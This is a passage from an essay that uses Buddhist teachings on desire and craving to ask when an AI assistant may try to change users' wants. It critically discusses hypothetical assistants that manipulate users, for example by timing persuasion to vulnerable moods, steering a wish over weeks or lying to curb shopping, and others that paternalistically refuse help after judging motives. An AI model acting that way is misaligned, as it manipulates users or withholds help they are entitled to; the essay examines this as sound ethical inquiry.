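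Developers could ask a panel of experienced Buddhist teachers to label requests, much as nine experts rated statements for the Nonattachment Scale. This would be worth doing if only to see how often the teachers agreed. If two of them gave the same label to only 75 per cent of requests, a classifier that matched one of them 80 per cent of the time would have learned that teacher's individual judgement. The teachers would also have only the same few sentences to judge from as the machine.

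### Three tasks that need different accuracy

How much this matters depends on what the assistant is trying to do. Judging a single request is the hardest task, because the assistant must decide at once from very little evidence. The accuracy it needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Reminding the woman with the phone to leave it in the kitchen does little harm, even if her motive turns out to be self-disgust. Giving the woman who wants to lose her appetite three months of skilled help in losing it could do serious harm. To keep craving-driven requests below 1 per cent of those accepted in the invented example, the classifier would have to be right about 98.5 per cent of the time on both kinds of request. Nothing in the research on scales, sampling or language models suggests that anyone could demonstrate such accuracy, even if some system had it.

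Following a pattern over months gives the assistant more evidence. It can check whether the man with the watches still wants to be free of auctions after a good week, or only at midnight after a loss. Repeated judgements can also reduce errors. If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time and judges the same person on five occasions, the majority verdict will be right about 94 per cent of the time, provided that its mistakes are independent. Mistakes about one person mostly aren't independent, because a man who flatters himself in March will flatter himself in the same way in April, and a model that tends to agree with him will accept his account both times.

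Long records can mislead in other ways. *No evidence for a reciprocal relationship* measured how often people gave in to desires that conflicted with their goals, using a week of phone prompts at the start, after three years and after six. The number of people completing the prompts fell from 331 to 240 and then to 170. It found no evidence that everyday failures of self-control and addictive behaviour reinforced each other over that time. A count of the nights when the accountant scrolled instead of walking may therefore say little about whether he is sliding into something worse. After some months, the assistant will also have caused part of the pattern it observes.

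Helping users examine their own motives needs the least accuracy, since the assistant doesn't have to judge which desire they have. It could ask the woman who wants to lose her appetite whether she would still want to if nobody ever saw her figure. She may answer honestly, or say what sounds good and think about it later. If the assistant has guessed wrong about her motive, the only harm is that she hears a question that doesn't apply to her.

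The assistant's questions could lead her, or it might congratulate her on whatever she replies. It would do better to ask about both sides, including what she enjoys about food and what she would miss. It could also ask where the wish came from, though she may find that the hardest question. *Why balance matters more than totals*, a recent paper on Buddhist practice and wellbeing, says that no validated instrument yet measures how well people see where their idea of a good life came from. If her own idea came partly from the assistant, she would need to see its earlier messages to find out.

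## Whether the user's aspiration can mark the limit of permissible influence

If an assistant can give people the very wish it then acts on, that wish doesn't limit the assistant much. To see how serious this is for the aspiration rule, it helps to set out why anyone would accept the rule. The case for it has four premises:

1. Nobody should deliberately change an adult's desires without that person's authority.
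2. A person's aspiration to be less driven by craving gives that authority.
3. Someone can tell this aspiration apart from craving.
4. Help that keeps to the aspiration stays within what the person authorised.

If all four are true, an AI system may try to weaken a user's cravings when the user aspires to this, but it oversteps if it does more.

### Objections to the premises

People often change one another's desires without asking. A friend who raves about climbing hopes you will want to try it. Kanwal and Tran point out that institutions do this on purpose. Aristotle thought that moral education should shape desire through habit, and public health officials try to make people want cigarettes less without getting each smoker's consent.

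These cases show that the premise about authority is too broad. The friend and the health official mostly say what they think, and the listener can argue or walk away. An assistant could do the same. It might tell a user that she has bought eleven pairs of shoes since March and ask whether she is pleased with them, and it would be odd to require her permission first. But it does need her permission before starting a sustained campaign to change her desires or using methods she can't contest. Kanwal and Tran think the requirements on an AI system should grow with its influence. This supports being stricter with an assistant than with the climber, because the assistant may talk to the user every day and remember what moved her last time.

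The premise also covers attempts to strengthen desires. A retailer's assistant that tries to make someone want a coat is trying to change her desires, and hardly anybody aspires to want more coats. A narrower rule that restricted only the weakening of cravings would let the assistant make her want the coat without permission, yet require permission to help her stop wanting it.

The premise that an aspiration gives authority confuses wanting with consenting. The smoker who wanted to quit hadn't given his sister permission to hide his cigarettes. The best reply is to take "asks for it" literally and require a request from the user. The aspiration still matters then, because requests are short and an assistant has to interpret them. Someone who types "help me want to shop less" may hope to clear a debt, free up her Saturdays or stop thinking about clothes at work. Each aim calls for different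 help and is met at a different point.

Nobody has shown that people or machines can reliably tell an aspiration from craving. A defender of the rule could drop the premise that they can and accept mixed motives, as Ānanda did with the envious monk. The rule would then no longer guarantee that the assistant helps only with wholesome wishes.

The last premise is a problem because "less driven by craving" has no natural boundary. Buddhists find craving behind much of what unawakened people do, so a general permission would let an assistant work on someone's ambition, marriage and taste in food. Even permission to change one desire tends to extend to others. Suppose a woman asks the assistant to weaken her desire to shop, and she shops because she feels plain beside her sister. To weaken the desire thoroughly, the assistant might have to deal with envy that she never mentioned. A surgeon who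 opens a knee and finds an unrelated growth normally closes up and asks the patient, unless waiting would be dangerous. The assistant can likewise ask the woman before it deals with her envy, since waiting would rarely be dangerous.

### How hearing a teaching leads to desire

The discussion so far has assumed that the user already has an aspiration. In the discourse *At Kīṭāgiri*, by contrast, some monks do not want the change the Buddha recommends. He has stopped eating at night, finds that he feels light and strong, and advises his monks to do the same. A group led by Assaji and Punabbasu reply that they eat in the evening, in the morning and at the wrong time during the day, and feel light and strong too. They see no reason to give up a benefit they have now for one that may come later.

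The Buddha sends for them and explains that people reach final knowledge gradually. Someone gains conviction in a teacher, visits him, grows close to him, listens, and hears the teaching. Chanda arises only after they have remembered, understood and accepted it. *MN 70 From… Kīṭāgirisutta* translates this step as "enthusiasm springs up". Willingness, contemplation and exertion follow. Chanda is the ninth of twelve steps, and the first five all involve the teacher.

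On this account other people help to cause wholesome desire, so a rule that accepted only uninfluenced aspirations would exclude the standard Buddhist case. Payutto adds in *Buddhadhamma* that chanda is "inherent in everyone", which suggests that a teacher awakens a desire the student already has. It would be dangerous for a designer to rely on this claim, because an assistant could then treat every user's hidden wish to be free of craving as a request. The rule should therefore require a wish that the user actually has and expresses.

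The monks at Kīṭāgiri have no such wish, but the Buddha still objects to their evening meals. He answers their argument by saying that some pleasant feelings make unwholesome qualities grow, and that he tells people to abandon those feelings only because he has seen this for himself. The monks haven't seen it, so they would have to take his word. A disciple with conviction, he says, thinks "He is the one who knows, not I." The Buddha calls the monks "foolish men" and tells them that they have shown none of the conviction, listening or desire he has described.

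This may be fair between a teacher and monks who have joined his order, but it would be a bad model for an assistant, whose users haven't joined anything like an order. Under the aspiration rule, an assistant could give the monks its opinion of late meals but would then have to let them eat late.

### Checking the teacher first

The Buddha describes the same twelve steps in *With Caṅkī*, but starts earlier, with an examination of the teacher. He tells Kāpadika, a sixteen-year-old brahmin student, that before people trust a monk, they should watch him to see whether greed, aversion or delusion could make him claim knowledge he doesn't have or urge others to do things that would harm them in the long run. They start visiting him only if he passes.

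A villager could watch a monk for months and see how he behaved when someone was rude to him. The user of an assistant sees little beyond her own conversations with it, and she may not know what instructions the company gave it. The greed could also be the company's rather than the assistant's. A company that charges a monthly fee for help with craving has a reason to convince people that they crave too much. Published instructions and outside tests on thousands of conversations could give her some of the evidence the villager got by watching, but she would have to trust the testers.

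The Buddha also warns Kāpadika that five grounds for belief can prove right or wrong. One of them is agreement after pondering a view, which is the step that gives rise to chanda. He says some things are "well-pondered and yet vain, empty, & false". So a person can follow every step in the right order and still want something because of a mistake. He advises saying "this is what I agree to, having pondered views" without concluding that only this is true. An assistant acting on someone's aspiration should leave it equally open to revision, for example by mentioning any evidence it finds against the plan.

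### "Converting magic"

Rival teachers accused the Buddha of something very like manufacturing consent. In dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, a man named Bhaddiya tells him of a rumour that he is a magician who uses "a converting magic" on other teachers' disciples. The Buddha tells Bhaddiya to judge by what he knows for himself, not by tradition, scripture, logic or the thought that "The ascetic is our guru". He then asks whether greed helps or harms the person in whom it arises. Bhaddiya answers that it harms them, says the same of hatred, delusion and vehemence, and agrees that the absence of these states does people good.

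Bhaddiya then asks to become a lay follower. The Buddha asks whether he had ever invited Bhaddiya to be his disciple, and Bhaddiya says no. Bhaddiya now thinks the magic is excellent and wishes his relatives would fall under it. The Buddha agrees that it would do everyone good, even the great sal trees, "if they could choose".

This is only a partial defence. The questions are leading, since few people would say that hatred is good for them, and a skilful salesman can also sell without saying "buy this". But Bhaddiya could check each answer against people he knew. He had also raised the accusation himself, so he was on his guard.

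The Buddha shows more restraint in *The Teaching to Upāli*. Upāli, a well-known supporter of the Jains, sets out to defeat the Buddha in debate, despite a fellow Jain's warning about the same magic. He then asks to become the Buddha's follower. The Buddha tells him to "Make a careful scrutiny" and to consider still giving food to the Jains, who have long depended on his household.

Upāli replies that this advice makes him even more pleased with the Buddha. He declares himself a follower a second and a third time, then goes home and tells his gatekeeper to keep the Jains out, though he will still send food to the gate. He changes more than the Buddha asked him to, and the Buddha's restraint helps persuade him. An assistant that says "take your time and talk to someone you trust" may also become more persuasive by saying so. It should still give this advice, but its developers shouldn't treat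 the advice as proof that the user's consent is free.

Timing is another difficulty. The Buddha waited until Upāli's mind was "ready" and "malleable" before teaching him the four noble truths. Good teachers and swindlers both wait until a person is receptive. An assistant that tracks a user's moods could find when she would agree to almost anything, such as at midnight on the day her credit card bill arrives. The Buddha's followers preserved both stories, so we don't know how the Jains saw these conversions.

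### May the assistant awaken the wish it acts on?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Telling them apart requires understanding how the change came about, and the wish alone doesn't show this. A woman might say "I want to shop less" because she thought about her evenings or because an assistant steered her towards it for six weeks. Edelman and colleagues likewise warn that, after long conversations, it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they simply accepted.

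One useful test is whether the person would keep the wish after learning exactly how it arose. A student who learns that her teacher chose certain examples to make her care about poverty will probably still care, because the examples were true and she can find others. A user who learns that her assistant brought up debt only on evenings when she sounded lonely may lose her wish to shop less, and she would be right to feel used. Unlike the student of a travelling teacher, she can reread the conversations to see how she was influenced. But she won't find what the assistant left out, and a user whom it had changed thoroughly enough might read them all and not mind.

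Warning people at the start isn't enough either. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) notes that users may not be aware of a chatbot's influence. It cites an earlier experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even though the researchers had told them about the bias.

It seems reasonable to let an assistant raise the subject, give its reasons and answer questions, as a friend might. But it shouldn't immediately treat the resulting wish as permission. A patient whose surgeon recommends an expensive operation is wise to get a second opinion, even if the surgeon is honest. The user could likewise talk to somebody else, or wait and see whether she comes back to the idea without a reminder. Waiting overnight may not be enough, since the shift in moral judgments that Teng and colleagues found lasted two weeks.

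If help is delayed, someone who sincerely wants it on Tuesday may have lost interest by the end of the month. A company could also avoid the delay by having one product raise the subject and another offer the help.

The Buddha's half-brother Nanda, who practised because the Buddha had promised him nymphs, is a harder case. In *Ud 3:2 Nanda (Nanda Sutta)*, the other monks start treating him as a hired hand and say that someone has bought him. They had a point. Nanda hadn't agreed to lose interest in the nymphs, and would presumably have refused. His later gratitude is weak evidence for the same reason that the vampires' enthusiasm for being vampires is. The aspiration rule would forbid an assistant to change a user's desires in this way. Anyone who thinks the Buddha treated Nanda well has to say that a teacher with the Buddha's insight may do things that an assistant may not.

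### Who decides which wishes are wholesome?

The Lotus Sūtra, a Mahāyāna scripture, contains a well-known defence of deceiving people for their own good. In one parable, a father whose house is on fire gets his children to stop playing and come outside by promising them toy carts that he doesn't have. Goodman (2011), in *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra*, describes this kind of example as weak paternalism, in which someone overrides a person who can't judge for themselves. But the sūtra also endorses deceiving ordinary adults for their own good, which people today would consider strong paternalism. Goodman explains this by the Mahāyāna belief that ordinary people are so irrational that, like the insane, they can't judge for themselves.

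Goodman finds some support in psychology for that view of human nature. He allows that some spiritual teachers may deceive students to benefit them, but he doesn't conclude that governments may deceive their citizens, because politicians aren't qualified to hold such power. The companies that build assistants seem much closer to politicians, since they have power over millions of strangers and interests of their own. Keown (1998), in *Paternalism in the Lotus Sūtra*, is more critical. He examines the common image of the Buddha as a doctor or wise father in light of modern medical ethics, and criticises what he sees as the beginnings of moral paternalism in Mahāyāna Buddhism.

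The aspiration rule is meant to prevent paternalism but may reintroduce it. If only wholesome aspirations count, someone has to decide which ones are wholesome. That decision depends on a view of what is good, so whoever makes it is partly deciding how the user should live. A woman who asks for help and is told that her reasons aren't good enough might well feel that the assistant is treating her like a child.

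A defender could rightly reply that refusing to help someone is much milder than changing them against their will, and therapists sometimes turn people away. But a therapist has usually met the person, while the assistant is working from a sentence or two. Edelman and colleagues warn that systems that try to infer people's "true" values may "project arbitrary interpretations onto user behavior". An assistant that refused because of such an interpretation would be paternalistic and wrong.

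### Users who don't share Buddhist values

Judging motives by Buddhist standards is also unfair to people with other standards. Suppose a man wants to spend less on clothes so that the older members of his church will respect him. He may have been brought up to value the respect of good people, and many moral philosophers would agree with him. Payutto would see his motive as craving for existence. An assistant that helped only with chanda would refuse him for a reason he doesn't accept, while helping a Buddhist neighbour whose motive met its standard.

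In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed an AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. They often wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". Others worried about bias, though they disagreed about its direction, and some suspected that companies, governments or "religious bodies" had put it there. An AI that applied a Buddhist test of motives without telling its users would confirm that suspicion.

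Tan's *Udumbarikā Sīhanāda Sutta* points to a discourse in which the Buddha tells followers of another teacher, "Let whoever is your teacher remain as your teacher", and says that they can keep their own training too. An assistant could follow this Buddhist precedent and draw on Catholic reasons to help a Catholic shop less.

Edelman and colleagues think that designers can specify the form of people's values without dictating the content, much as a grammar allows people to say different things. The distinction between chanda and taṇhā does dictate content, because it counts the wish for admiration as a fault whatever the person's own tradition teaches. A rule that refers only to "the user's own aspiration", without requiring that it be wholesome, comes much closer to specifying form alone. It isn't perfectly neutral, because it takes people's considered wishes about themselves more seriously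 than some would. But it affects only those who ask for help, so a contented hedonist can ignore it.

### Three people who want to want less

Suppose Ruth, Colin and Dina each type "help me want to shop less". Ruth has noticed that a new purchase pleases her for about an hour, and she would rather spend the money and time on her garden. Colin has hidden a credit card statement from his wife and can't stand the person he has become. Dina has started seeing a man who often mentions how little he owns, and she wants him to think she doesn't care about buying things. By Payutto's criteria, Ruth's wish is mostly chanda, Colin's is probably craving for non-existence, and Dina's is craving for existence.

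Developers could apply the aspiration rule in at least three ways. The assistant could help only if it judged the wish wholesome. It could require an explicit request and ignore the motive. Or it could ask the user whether the wish comes from wholesome desire or craving, and let the user decide what to do about the answer. Two rival limits don't depend on aspiration. One bans manipulative means, and the other bans every deliberate attempt to change desires. The table assumes that the assistant reads all three motives correctly, which is optimistic.

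| Limit | Ruth (understanding) | Colin (shame) | Dina (to impress a partner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI certifies the motive** | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Explicit request, whatever the motive** | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| **Question the user answers** | Asks, then helps | Asks, then helps if he still wants it | Asks, then helps if she still wants it |
| **Ban on manipulative means** | May help honestly, even if she hadn't asked | The same, but may not exploit his shame | The same, but may not exploit her fear of losing him |
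| **Ban on all deliberate change of desires** | Helps her buy less but not want less | Helps him buy less but not want less | Helps her buy less but not want less |

Certifying the motive follows the Buddhist distinction most closely, but it treats Colin worst. He probably needs help most, and he is refused on a night when he already thinks he is worthless. Dina is refused too, although her motive is no worse than that of Ānanda's monk. She can also come back the next day and give Ruth's reasons instead.

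Requiring only a request treats all three as adults and is closest to what doctors do. But if the assistant does exactly what Colin says and simply makes shopping seem dull, he may still be ashamed of himself and still be hiding the statement. This version would also help the woman who wants to lose her appetite so that people will admire her, so it needs a separate limit on harm. The assistant could then refuse her because starving is dangerous, explain the danger, and give the same answer to someone with purer motives. Refusing is still somewhat paternalistic, as it is when a surgeon declines to operate, but it doesn't require the assistant to judge whose wishes are wholesome.

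After describing the wholesome wish for a healthy body, Payutto asks how it compares with craving for beauty and leaves the answer to the reader's "wise inquiry". Similarly, an assistant could ask all three shoppers what would be better if they wanted to shop less, and whether they would still want the change if nobody else ever knew about it. The shoppers wouldn't need to know any Buddhist terms to answer.

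Ruth would say something about her garden and get started. Dina might admit that she wouldn't bother if her boyfriend never found out. She might go ahead anyway, or decide that she likes her coats and he will have to put up with them. Colin might say that he would stop feeling disgusting. The assistant could then suggest that he start with the hidden statement and a conversation with his wife. Afterwards he may find that he mostly wanted to stop keeping secrets. If he still wants to lose interest in shopping, the assistant can help him do that.

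The assistant has to help Dina however she answers the question, even if she cheerfully says that it is all for the boyfriend. If it helped only when she gave a good answer, it would be certifying her motive after all, and she would soon learn what to say. The distinction between chanda and taṇhā can still make a difference, because she can use it herself before the change alters how she judges things. Colin may hear "why do you want this?" as one more accusation, so he should be able to skip the question.

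The question version is probably the best of the three, provided that permission comes from the request and the limit on harm still applies. It allows for mixed motives, as Ānanda did, and gives Colin a chance to notice that he is asking for the wrong thing. But it doesn't guarantee that the assistant acts only on wholesome desire.

### Rules that leave aspiration out

AI companies have already written bans on manipulation, and such a ban forbids some influence that the aspiration rule would permit. Ruth has asked to want fewer clothes. The aspiration rule alone would let the assistant tell her, falsely, that her favourite shop uses child labour, because this would help bring about the change she asked for, but a ban on manipulation would forbid the lie.

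But the ban doesn't settle whether the assistant should try to change her desires at all. Every morning for a year, the assistant could send her an honest argument against shopping without breaking the ban, even if she had never raised the subject. A designer therefore needs one limit on whether the assistant may try to change someone's desires and another on how it may do so.

The ban on manipulation isn't easy to apply. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to reliably tell whether an AI is giving people genuine moral help or subtly manipulating them. Still, evidence about manipulation is easier to get than evidence about users' motives. Developers can examine what the assistant did and test it on thousands of invented customers, but to certify Colin's motive they would have to know what is going on in his mind.

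A ban on all deliberate changes to desire is simpler, and it might suit the respondents who want AI to leave decisions to people. Kanwal and Tran's point that some influence is unavoidable doesn't count against the ban, because developers can still stop trying to change desires. A more serious problem is that helping people act differently often changes what they want. If the assistant suggests that Ruth keep a spending diary, she will probably want to shop less after a few weeks, and its developers will know this. Under a total ban, they would have an incentive to call such effects unintended.

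Whether a total ban is worth its drawbacks may depend on who runs the assistant and who uses it. A ban seems about right for a retailer's assistant, since the retailer profits when people want more, and for an assistant made for young children, who can't give the permission the aspiration rule requires. But when adults seek out a service to change a habit, the ban would rule out the help they came for. Ruth would get a spending limit and a website blocker but would still want the coats.
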